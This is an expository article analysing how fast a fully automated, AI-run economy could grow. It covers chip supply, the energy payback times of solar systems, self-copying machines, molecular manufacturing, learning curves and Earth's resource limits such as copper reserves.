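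Despite these shortages, the capacity of data centres built for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. That is a growth rate of at least 0.73 per year, close to Binder's rate for a fully automated economy. But some of this growth probably came from fabs that switched from phone and computer chips to AI chips, and a fab can switch only once. The IEA expects slower growth from here, with electricity use in AI data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030, a rate of 0.22 per year. Newer chips will do more computing with the same electricity, however.

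### Whether chips would limit an industrial explosion

Some people who expect rapid automation think advanced chips would be the hardest kind of capital to double every year. They doubt that even enormous spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough. The problem might not appear at once, but after four doublings ASML would have to make 800 machines a year instead of 50, and its mirror and laser suppliers would have to grow just as much.

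Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long lead times by building more capacity early. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an economy would grow at 0.70 per year if all its capital came into use immediately. If chip production is 1% of that capital and takes three years to come into use, growth falls only to 0.66. If chip production is 10% of the capital, growth falls to 0.51 and the economy doubles every 16 months instead of 12.

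This calculation assumes that twice the money buys twice as many fabs, which the other side doubts. An input that makes up a small share of total cost can still be a bottleneck if nothing can replace it. Reducers, for example, are a tiny part of the world economy, but their supply would limit production of humanoid robots to 500,000 a year until manufacturers made more reducers. Binder's broad industry categories could hide such a shortage, and he has not studied chip production in detail.

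The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. Binder's growth rate applies once the economy has the right mix of industries, including enough fabs. A chip shortage could slow growth before then and still have little effect on the eventual rate.

The severity of any shortage would depend heavily on how much computing each AI worker needs. On Binder's central estimate, one server with eight chips replaces about 130 people. Replacing all 3.6 billion workers would take 28 million servers and cost $12 trillion, about 17 years of AI investment at the 2026 level. At 12 kW each, the servers would use 330 GW, six times what data centres use now. If AI needed ten times as much computing, the cost would be close to a year of world output, and the servers would use as much electricity as the whole world does today. Heavy industry employs only a small part of the workforce, so an industrial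 explosion could start with far fewer servers.

Measuring how much computing AI uses to do whole jobs would therefore help settle the dispute. The available evidence is mixed. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses, such as AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

A study of the chip industry like Denain and Rivière's list of robot parts would also help. For each machine and material, it would record how much the world makes, how many companies can make it and how long they would take to double their output. If only one or two companies make an essential part and need five years to double production, Binder's argument fails for the first several doublings, unless older kinds of chip can do the work. Fabs can make these older chips without extreme ultraviolet machines,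 but the same computing would take more silicon and electricity.

The memory shortage is an early test, since buyers have plenty of money and a strong reason to pay for new plants. If output doubles within two or three years and prices fall, that would support Binder's view. If prices stay high for years while output grows only 10 or 20% a year, chips would look more like a lasting bottleneck, provided manufacturers were trying to expand and not holding back for fear of a slump.

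## How quickly an energy system repays the energy used to build it

More factories would end a shortage of turbines or transformers, but building a power supply also takes energy. Before a solar farm delivers any energy, somebody has to smelt its metal, purify its silicon and melt its glass. An energy system's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as its construction used. This time limits how fast an economy running on the system can grow.

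### The payback bound

Suppose that a solar panel takes 100 MJ to build and delivers 10 MJ a day, so it repays its energy in ten days. If all the energy goes into making more panels, ten panels deliver enough each day for one new panel. With N panels and a payback time T, the fastest possible growth is

dN/dt = N/T, so g ≤ 1/T.

In this example g is at most 0.1 per day, so the number of panels takes at least 6.9 days to double (0.693 × 10). Doubling is quicker than payback because each new panel immediately starts supplying energy to build more. The limit applies even if labour, machines and raw materials cost nothing.

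In practice, most energy goes to uses other than making panels. If panel makers receive a share s of the panels' output and the energy payback time is T, growth is at most s/T, so growing at rate g requires a share gT. Solar power grew 30% in 2025, which is a continuous rate of 0.26 per year. With a payback time of about a year, making new panels therefore used the equivalent of roughly a quarter of the energy that solar panels supplied.

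The share of electricity needed to build new solar panels was once much higher. R&D World reported a projection that solar would supply about 10% of the world's electricity by 2020 if its rapid growth continued, though solar ended up growing more slowly. At the energy payback times of that period, making and installing new panels would have used about 9% of the world's electricity, nearly all of solar's projected output. That figure would have been below 2% if the energy needed per panel kept falling at its usual pace.

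A solar breeder is an energy system that powers its own reproduction. A 1977 study of silicon panels, *Solar breeder*, counted the energy in factory equipment and overheads as well as in the panels. Gusdorf (1992), in *Energy paybacks and renewable breeders*, found problems in earlier researchers' equations and argued that physical demonstrations were important.

### Embodied energy and the thermodynamic floor

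The energy it takes to make a material or device is called its embodied energy. Part of it is unavoidable, because the laws of physics set a minimum energy, called the thermodynamic floor, for turning a natural raw material into a given product. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron. Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly, so its floor is 29 MJ per kilogram.

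Copper is different because most of its ore contains sulphur, and the sulphur's reaction with oxygen releases more energy than separating the metal needs. The theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is therefore below zero. Copper still takes a lot of energy to produce, mainly because mines must dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

| Material | Embodied energy today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
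|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below 0 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |

Binder compared 123 materials in this way and found that most floors lie between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The gaps in the table look larger than they are because the figures for today count electricity as the fuel a power station would burn to generate it, which contains more energy than the electricity itself. The world's best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the floor, a ratio that has barely changed in decades.

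Closing the last part of the gap usually requires extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, which takes energy to build. Even a wide gap can be hard to narrow. Titanium producers, for example, still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

If better smelting can at most halve the energy needed to produce a kilogram of metal, it can at most halve the payback time of equipment made from that metal. Using less material can save far more, because the embodied energy per kilogram of most materials differs by no more than a factor of ten or so, whereas one layer of a solar panel can be thousands of times thinner than another.

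### Payback times today

Solar panels have already improved mostly by using less material. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives an energy payback time of about one year, depending on location. The 2025 edition gives 1.1 years for systems in northern Europe and 0.9 for those in the south. Manufacturers used about 16 grams of silicon per watt of peak output in 2004 and 2 grams in 2024. They cut thinner wafers and use finer diamond wires, which turn less of the silicon into sawdust, as a contributor to a survey of solar factories explains in pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026).

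Published payback times for solar panels usually count a panel's output as the fuel it saves at a power station. If the station turns 40% of its fuel's heat into electricity, this makes the payback time 2.5 times shorter than counting the electricity directly. A solar economy would have no fuel to save, so counting the electricity directly is more relevant there.

Binder instead estimates payback times from the US input-output tables. For each industry, he calculates how long the industry takes to produce the amount of its own product that goes into building its capital, including what its suppliers use. He assumes that robots do all the work, plants run day and night, and nobody builds anything for human workers.

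| Industry | Payback time today | Payback time if solar electricity replaces fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 40 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The 30-day figure for electricity is misleadingly short because it counts only the electricity used to build power stations, and most of the energy used to build them now comes directly from coal, oil and gas. Binder notes that engineering estimates, which count all the energy, give a payback time of around a year for present-day energy sources. In an economy where every furnace and truck ran on electricity, the payback time for solar power would rise to 1.6 years. That would limit growth to 0.64 per year, or one doubling every 13 months.

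The whole economy's growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, so doubling takes 17 months instead of seven. (The rate of 0.88 that Binder gives elsewhere for an economy without human workers includes building delays.) In his later article, Binder puts the doubling time after a switch away from fossil fuels "closer to two years than one". So with today's equipment, solar power would be the tightest bottleneck among these industries, but not the only one. Making all energy free would raise the rate of 1.15 to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

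### A solar power system that lasts one year

Binder uses a detailed design for a solar power system to estimate how short the payback time could become with known physics and a few decades of engineering. He rules out wind and hydropower because there is too little of either, and fossil fuels because they run out and warm the climate. Nuclear power could also have a short payback time, but large plants take a long time to build.

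Solar farms today last about 25 years, and most of a panel's mass protects it from the weather for that long. A fast-growing economy would gain little from panels that last this long. If the number of panels doubled every month, only one in 4,096 would be more than a year old, even if none had ever failed. Binder therefore designs every part to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs sunlight well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. Each square metre of film weighs 100 grams, slightly more than office paper, and takes 4.1 MJ to make. About half of that energy goes into the plastic sheets, and most of the rest goes into thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture.

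Averaged over day and night, a sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre. The panel converts 25% of this to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and other causes, which leaves 40 watts per square metre. Dividing the panel's embodied energy per square metre by this output gives 0.10 MJ per watt. This is equivalent to 100,000 seconds of output, so the panel alone repays its energy in 1.2 days.

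Copper cables carry the panels' power 30 to 50 metres to the middle of each hectare, where a converter raises the voltage for transmission. The cables and converters together add about half as much embodied energy as the panels. The best modern converters use silicon carbide, but its crystals grow too slowly for such rapid expansion, so Binder uses ordinary silicon and accepts a heavier device.

**Transmission lines** are bare aluminium wires on steel towers. Each kilometre needs 16 grams of metal and insulators per kilowatt. Higher voltages allow thinner wires but require taller towers. The best compromise is around 500,000 volts on each of the two wires.

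**Storage** uses iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron. Building one megajoule (MJ) of storage capacity takes 3.8 MJ of energy. More than a third of that is for the first charge, which turns iron ore into metal and uses some energy that the battery never returns. The batteries return only 55% of the energy they take in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material.

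The table gives the embodied energy per watt delivered to the user. The first four columns of figures are for a system with storage.

| Distance | Panels (MJ/W) | Cables, converters and lines (MJ/W) | Storage (MJ/W) | Payback with storage | Payback without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 4.3 days | 1.7 days |
| 100 km | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 4.8 days | 2.7 days |
| 500 km | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.2 days | 6.7 days |
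| 1,000 km | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 10.4 days | 12.3 days |
| 3,000 km | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 28.4 days | 43.1 days |

Distance matters so much because the panels are extremely light, while every kilometre of line adds metal. At 1,000 km, the electrical equipment accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. Longer lines also lose more power, so delivering the same amount over 3,000 km takes 46% more panels. Putting factories next to the solar fields would avoid most of the extra equipment and power loss.

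Adding batteries to a solar power system lengthens its energy payback time when the transmission line is short, but shortens it when the line is long. Without storage, the line has to carry the whole day's energy while the sun shines, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as a line that carries the same energy evenly over 24 hours. At a line length between 500 and 1,000 km, the energy saved by using less aluminium begins to exceed the energy needed to make the batteries.

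If every material could be made with the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the payback time at 1,000 km with storage would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Metal supplies would not limit the first few doublings of world power, although some elements would run short later.

### The energy in the factories

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy used to build the smelters and factories that make the parts. This omission hardly matters for industry today, because a smelter works for decades and takes far less energy to build than it uses to make metal over its lifetime. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the omission matters more, because most smelters have been running for only a few weeks and have made little metal over which to spread the energy used to build them.

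Binder describes each plant by its break-even time, which is how long it must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy used to build it. For example, one aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build. In a year it makes 810 tonnes of metal with an embodied energy of 62 million MJ, so it breaks even after 16 days.

When an economy grows at rate g, the average age of its machines is 1/g. At 0.05 per day that is 20 days, so the smelting cell adds 16/20, or 80%, to the energy cost of its aluminium. In general, a plant with break-even time b adds a fraction bg to the energy used directly in its step. Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time of T + Cg. Here T is the payback time without factories, and C is the sum of each step's direct payback time multiplied by its break-even time. Since g can be at most one divided by the total payback time,

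g = 1/(T + Cg), or Cg² + Tg − 1 = 0.

For the system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, T is 10.4 days and C is 154 days squared. The solution is

g = [−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)]/(2 × 154) = 0.054 per day,

which means doubling every 13 days. Without the factories it would be seven. Aluminium smelting, tower fabrication and the production of silicon power electronics account for 60% of C.

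Delays raise the figure to 16 days. Most of the energy that goes into the solar power system is used only a day or two before the panels start working. Part of that delay occurs because a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. The delay for factories is usually two to three weeks, and up to five for a smelting cell or kiln that has to heat up slowly. In all four designs Binder tests, with or without storage and at 0 or 1,000 km, doubling takes between about ten days and a month, even if each step in the supply chain adds 12 days of transport and waiting.

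Two or three weeks is very fast for building a factory. Even Tesla's Shanghai plant took about nine months to start trial production. If the energy used to build factories had an average delay of half a year, and all other energy had no delay, doubling would take about six weeks. That is much slower than 16 days but about ten times as fast as the 17-month doubling that today's solar equipment would allow.

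### Untested parts of the design

No company sells a perovskite panel like Binder's. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency, so 25% for a complete panel would be close to the record. Nobody has shown that such a thin film would survive a year outdoors, but a shorter life would do little harm to fast growth. If panels failed after 90 days while their number doubled every 16 days, only about 2% of all panels ever built would be old enough to have failed. Once growth slowed, replacing the panels four times a year would be a bigger burden.

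The batteries depend on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, which has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while a year of continuous service is 8,760 hours. If this catalyst fails, the design would not be ruined, because Binder calculates that simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

The figures for the factories are less certain. Binder used the AI model Claude to design the lightest plant for each of 36 steps and estimate its construction time. He checked the ten most important designs against present-day industries. For a given throughput, most would take less energy to build than their present-day counterparts, by a factor of up to six. The trucks would have to be 19 times better, mainly by running around the clock.

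He also repeated the calculation using the capital that US industries actually hold. Without delays, doubling then took 32 days. The two results agree to within a factor of three, which is good evidence that the AI's plant designs are not wildly optimistic. The comparison does not test the construction times or show that all the parts would work together.

These results apply only to the energy supply. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than aluminium wire or plastic film. Binder thinks they could hold back growth more than energy does, though he finds their limits harder to calculate.

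### Energy returns in a growth model

Many energy researchers worry about the opposite problem, that an economy will have to spend so much energy producing energy that too little remains for anything else. They measure this with the energy return on investment, the energy gained per unit of energy spent getting it. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine 2025) builds this concern into a standard growth model to find when energy would stall growth. The model has no technological progress, so any lasting growth in output per person has to come from energy.

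Whether output per person can shrink permanently depends on how people obtain energy. More miners can get more coal out of an existing mine, but extra workers do little to increase the output of an existing oil well or solar panel. With oil or solar power, output per person can therefore shrink permanently if labour and machines are poor substitutes for energy in building new wells or panels, and if each unit of energy invested yields too little energy. Keeping output per person constant would then take more energy than the economy produces.

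Lemoine defines the return at any moment as the energy invested plus the resulting growth in supply, divided by the energy invested. This return must exceed 1 plus the population growth rate to keep energy per person from falling, so the threshold is 1.01 if the population grows by 1% a year. But the return is a poor warning sign. In the simulations, it can stay above the threshold while output per person is already falling, and it can drop towards the threshold in an economy with plenty of energy.

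Payback time gives a simpler test for the strictest case, in which nothing can replace energy in making panels. If a fraction λ of panels wears out each year and the population grows at rate n, keeping energy per person constant takes a share T(λ + n) of all energy, where T is the payback time in years. With λ at 4% and n at 1%, that share is 5% if T is one year, and growth would stall only if T reached 20 years.

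Lemoine also finds two ways in which solar power could drive growth without new technology. In the first, energy replaces nearly all the labour and ordinary machinery used to make panels, which is hard to picture, since energy alone cannot assemble anything. In the second, robots make the panels and also use energy to make more robots. The numbers of panels and robots can then grow together indefinitely if both are productive enough. This is similar to Binder's idea of an industry that copies itself.

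In Lemoine's model, output per person grows much more slowly than energy per person, because people still have to make the final goods. If α_E and α_L are the weights of energy and labour in producing those goods, output per person grows at α_E/(α_E + α_L) times the rate of energy per person. With weights of 0.05 and 0.6, for example, 10% annual growth in energy per person would raise output per person by only 0.8% a year. Full automation would remove this drag. The model has not yet produced a forecast, because the part that applies it to real energy data is unfinished.

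Complete renewable systems may have much longer payback times than panels alone. In two analyses that Lemoine cites, a whole system returns about five times the energy invested in it. If that is the total over a 25-year life, the payback time is five years, and keeping energy per person constant would take a quarter of the supply. That would be a heavy burden, but it would not stall the economy. A five-year payback time would rule out annual doubling, however, because the system would take at least three and a half years to double even if all its energy went into building more of it.

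## How machine size and new technology change the speed of production

Binder's solar design takes only days to generate the energy used to build it, because it uses so little material. Smaller machines could speed up other kinds of production, since small parts travel shorter distances. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought think better and smaller machines could eventually cut the doubling time of robots from about a year to weeks or days.

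### Why smaller machines work faster

A robot arm picks up a part, swings it into place and swings back. Starting and stopping take force, and an arm that moves too fast will bend or break. Suppose an engineer makes every dimension of the arm N times smaller but keeps its tip moving at the same speed v. The distance is N times shorter, so each cycle takes 1/N of the time. The stress in the arm, which is force divided by cross-section, does not change. For an arm of length L and density ρ, mass is proportional to L³, acceleration to v²/L and cross-section to L², so

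stress ∝ ρL³ × (v²/L)/L² = ρv².

The length cancels out, so a tiny steel arm can safely move as fast as a large one. Each small machine handles far less material because its products are N³ times lighter, but the machine is also N³ times lighter and completes N times as many cycles. A kilogram of small machinery therefore makes N times as much as a kilogram of large machinery.

Other processes depend on size in different ways:

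| Process | Effect of making everything N times smaller |
|---|---|
| Cutting, carrying and assembling at a fixed speed | N times faster |
| Diffusion, and heat flow through a solid | N² times faster |
| Chemical reactions in a well-mixed material | No change |
| Keeping a furnace hot | N times as much heat lost per kilogram of contents |
| Transport between distant sites | No change |

A small molecule takes more than half a day to diffuse one centimetre through still water, but only about half a millisecond to diffuse one micrometre. Smaller equipment therefore makes drying and heating much faster, but cement hardens at the same rate in a small block as in a large one.

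Waste heat limits how closely small machines can be packed. A kilogram of machinery that works N times faster gives off N times as much heat. A single small machine stays cool because it has more surface area for its weight, but in a warehouse full of them, N times as much heat has to leave through the same walls. Spreading the machines out solves this problem but makes trips between them longer.

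### A machine shop at one-fifth scale

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) used this scaling to design a metal shed one metre across that could build a copy of itself. The shed weighs 50 kg and contains a two-armed, 30-centimetre robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools, all about a fifth of normal size.

He first estimated from the prices of ordinary machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to build another full-size machine shop. A professional machinist agreed. The small shed works five times faster because of its size and four times faster because it never rests, but he doubled the time because robots are clumsier than people:

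1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

A full-size shop run by robots would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years of copying, one shed of small machines would have grown to about 50,000 tonnes of machinery, and one full-size shop to only 100 tonnes. Even an economy that wanted large machines should therefore do most of its copying at the small scale and build the large ones at the end. Feynman stopped at one-fifth scale because anything smaller would need watchmakers' methods. Electric motors also take up a larger share of a machine's space as the machine shrinks.

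The five-week estimate covers only the metalworking. The shed also needs cast steel, electronics, lubricant and other supplies from outside industries, which may grow more slowly. A steel mill can't shrink much because a small amount of molten steel cools too fast. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical batch is a cubic metre, so one mill would supply about 15,000 sheds.

Electricity is another problem. Each shed uses 3 kW, or about 190 MJ per kilogram of new machinery, roughly 15 times the embodied energy of steel. The billion sheds Feynman imagines after three years would use 3 TW, nearly as much electricity as the whole world uses now.

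An engineer who commented on Feynman's essay described a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate its machining. Workers still had to change cutting edges once or twice a shift and then spend 30 to 60 minutes adjusting the machines. Some had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The commenter estimated that building a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. That much work is a serious obstacle for a company today, but it would be a much smaller one for an economy with millions of AI engineers.

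### Designs for self-copying machines

Engineers have proposed self-copying machines since the 1950s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared nine such machines, most of them never built, with 126 living species. Across nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, the time t that something takes to copy itself roughly follows

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4) seconds,

where M is its mass in kilograms. A machine or organism 10,000 times lighter therefore copies itself about ten times faster. This is a weaker effect than in the robot-arm calculation, where time is proportional to length, or M^(1/3). A machine at one-fifth scale would be 3.3 times faster by the formula for living things, but five times faster by the mechanical rule.

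| Proposed machine | Mass | Designers' estimate | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon, a small self-copying robot | 20 kg | 5 months | 14 months |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Self-copying space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe these designs as close to the trend. On a chart with such a wide range, a tenfold difference looks small, but it is the difference between doubling every year and doubling every ten years. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting how fast a particular factory could copy itself.

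A machine's inputs can affect how fast it copies itself as much as its size does. One working LEGO robot copies itself much faster than its weight would suggest because it is simple and assembles ready-made parts instead of making them from raw materials.

There has been little practical work on machines that do more than this. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* attributes the neglect partly to a "giggle factor", meaning that the idea sounds silly because in everyday experience a factory is much bigger than the things it makes.

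### How fast living things multiply

Living things can copy themselves much faster than any of these designs, at least under good conditions. The figures for bacteria come from Nahas's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, those for algae from Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, and those for animals from Forethought.

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Clostridium perfringens* (bacterium) | 6 minutes | No oxygen |
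| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | 9.4 minutes | Best laboratory conditions |
| *E. coli* (bacterium) | 20 minutes | Best laboratory conditions |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | About 2 hours | Good growing conditions |
| Fruit flies | About 1 day | 29 °C, unlimited food, every egg survives |
| Rats | 6 weeks | Good conditions |

Bacterial growth has a speed limit much like an energy payback time. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are themselves partly made of protein. An *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and can join about 15 of them per second, so it needs about 8.3 minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. Even if ribosomes made only more ribosomes, their number could not double in less than 0.693 × 8.3 = 5.8 minutes. *E. coli* takes longer because its ribosomes also have to make the protein for the rest of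 the cell.

*E. coli* also shows that a system can double in less time than its slowest production step takes. Copying its DNA takes 40 minutes, yet the cell divides every 20, because it starts new copies before the earlier ones are finished. A factory owner can likewise start building the next plant before the last one opens. The delay still slows growth, but it does not set a minimum doubling time.

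The bacteria in these experiments live on nutrients made by other organisms or chemists, whereas industry must start with rock. Algae are a better comparison because they build themselves from light, air, water and dissolved minerals. They show that a system can collect its own energy and double within hours. But they can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures, so Binder concludes that nothing like them could power an economy.

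Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats as examples because these animals have brains and can behave in complicated ways. A pair of flies could produce 200 adult offspring in eight days, but flies are too weak to build a factory, and no AI could give them detailed instructions. Rats are stronger and cleverer but, like flies, they eat ready-made food and build nothing like a steelworks. The examples show that complex things can copy themselves in days or weeks, but not that machines able to smelt metal and make computer chips could do so.

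Machines might be able to copy themselves faster than organisms do. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce in the wild, which is different from copying themselves as fast as physics allows.

### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would use machines with arms a fraction of a micrometre long to put molecules together in a planned order. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that moving individual atoms would not violate the laws of physics. Freitas and Merkle recount that he proposed a machine shop that would build a smaller one, which would then build an even smaller one.

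Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, in more technical detail, in *Nanosystems* (1992). In the earlier book, he imagined a self-copying machine of about a billion atoms. If it could place a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Freitas and Merkle also use a doubling time of about 1,000 seconds. They argue that self-copying machines will make commercial sense only if they are tiny. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, which could take ordinary machinery 2 to 20 years, and by then the first machines might be obsolete. They expect tiny machines to do it in about two and a half days, which works out to nearly three hours per doubling. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, it would take less than six hours. Their detailed design would be much slower than living things of the same size. They think later designs could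 be 10 to 100 times more efficient than biology, but would need more power for their weight.

The chemist Richard Smalley raised the best-known objection to controlled molecular assembly in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there is no room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding. Drexler replied that ribosomes already build precise molecules without such fingers. Ribosomes are good evidence that controlled assembly is possible, but they work in water and make only proteins, so they are weak evidence that machines could assemble metals or hard crystals the same way.

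Experiments are still far from producing a molecular machine that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals. In 1989, IBM researchers used a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials at a temperature near absolute zero. Scientists have since made electronic devices from single atoms and moving arms from DNA. Binder's 2026 estimates exclude self-copying molecular machines as speculative.

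Even if molecular manufacturing worked, it would need energy to separate atoms from their ores. Binder's solar film takes about 100 times as much energy to make as it delivers in 1,000 seconds. If the energy needed per kilogram stayed the same, the film could weigh only one gram per square metre to generate as much energy in 1,000 seconds as it took to make. Its light-absorbing layers alone weigh more than that now. Tiny machines might double every 1,000 seconds for a while on stored fuel, as bacteria do on sugar, but an economy that runs on sunlight could not grow that fast.

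### Learning curves

Better technology can also speed up growth without making machines smaller. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles. This relationship is called a learning curve. If cumulative production rises from Q₀ to Q, the cost C falls from C₀ to

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b),

and it halves after 1/b doublings. For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost halves after about three.

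Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates for several industries:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Computer hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figures are not all comparable. Those for agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law are based on doublings of total research spending instead of production. The robot figure comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data.

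Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They expect costs to halve after every one to five doublings of the number of robots, so growth would get steadily faster. The next table starts with a doubling time of one year and assumes that costs fall smoothly along the learning curve.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Increase in production before it doubles weekly | Time taken |
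|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 380-million-fold | 7.1 years |

One analysis starts with the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made by 2025 and estimates that the Earth has enough energy for a billion times as many. As the number of robots approached that limit, it would double every few days if costs halve every five doublings, every few hours if they halve every three, and in less than a second if they halve every one. The last result is absurd, so the learning curve must stop somewhere. The analysis's final estimate for the fastest doubling time is days or weeks, based mainly on evidence from animals.

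The billionfold increase is possible only because there are so few humanoid robots today, whereas the world already has buildings, power systems and ordinary machinery in large quantities. Forethought itself allows for only a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in energy use. If costs halve every three doublings, this increase would shorten the doubling time from a year to between two and five weeks. If costs halve every five doublings, the doubling time would fall only to between 8 and 13 weeks.

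Past learning curves may also overstate the effect of experience on growth, because part of the fall in costs came from using less labour. Under full automation labour is already cheap, so growth depends on using less capital per unit of output. US industry came to use more capital per unit between 1947 and 2017, despite its growing manufacturing experience.

Engineers in an automated economy would have a strong reason to reverse this trend. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and expects their inventions to make estimates based on present technology obsolete. That is a good reason to expect growth to speed up, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

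### Whether doubling could take only weeks or days

Construction delays make the last steps of this acceleration much harder. The table uses the earlier equation for a one-product economy, g = a × e^(−gτ), to show how long doubling takes when every new machine starts work only after a delay.

| Doubling time without delays | 1-week delay | 1-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11 days | 20 days | 59 days |
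| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days | 36 days |

With a six-month delay, machines productive enough to double every day would still take five weeks to double. Doubling every few weeks therefore requires average delays of about a month or less, and doubling every few days requires delays of about a week or less. Lighter buildings and smaller equipment would help shorten the delays. Other materials would have to replace concrete parts that take two weeks to harden, at least where those parts are a large share of the cost.

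Energy requirements also make doubling in weeks much more plausible than doubling in days. Binder's solar systems could double in about ten days to a month, even with their factories included. To double every day, an energy system would have to generate as much energy as was used to build it within 1.4 days. Binder's fastest design, which has no batteries or long-distance lines, needs 1.7 days to generate the energy used to make its panels, cables and converters alone. If every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, this would fall to 0.4 days. That would leave one day to generate the energy used to build the factories, and the panels would be in the dark for about half of that day.

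## How large an economy the Earth can support

An energy supply that doubled every few weeks would reach Earth's physical limits within about a year. At Binder's more cautious doubling time of 1.2 years, which allows for ordinary factories and building delays, it would reach them in about a decade. These limits depend on how much metal and fuel the crust holds, how much sunlight reaches the ground, and how much heat the planet can shed.

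### Reserves and resources

Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and the world's reserves are 980 million tonnes, according to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Reserves equal about 43 years of production at that rate, but copper will not run out then, because reserves are only the deposits that companies could mine profitably at today's prices and with today's methods. Resources also include known deposits too poor to mine now, and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. The USGS estimates that known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in 2015 and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion.

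Reserves can grow while companies are mining them, because exploration and higher prices add new deposits. The International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* gives an older USGS figure of 890 million tonnes for copper reserves. The present figure is a tenth higher, although companies have mined more than 20 million tonnes a year since then.

Arndt and Philibert (2025) conclude from this history that copper supplies can keep up with the switch to clean energy with only a small fall in ore quality. Arndt also argues in *Future Global Mineral Resources* that most estimates of copper resources are much too low. But their optimism is about ordinary growth in demand. The USGS total of 5 billion tonnes would last more than 200 years at today's rate of mining, 67 years if mining grew by 3% a year, and just over eight years if mining doubled every 1.2 years.

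### Falling ore grades

A metal becomes harder to extract long before it runs out, because the grade of its ore (the share that is metal) falls. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today, so each tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of rock instead of 50. Halving the grade doubles the rock needed per tonne of metal, and with it the energy and machinery for digging and crushing.

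The total cost of the metal rises more slowly. Mines first turn the ore into a concentrate, which for copper is about 30% metal, and smelting the concentrate costs the same whatever the ore's grade. Binder cites a statistical comparison of 34 metals, which found that halving the grade raises the energy needed for the whole process by about 50%.

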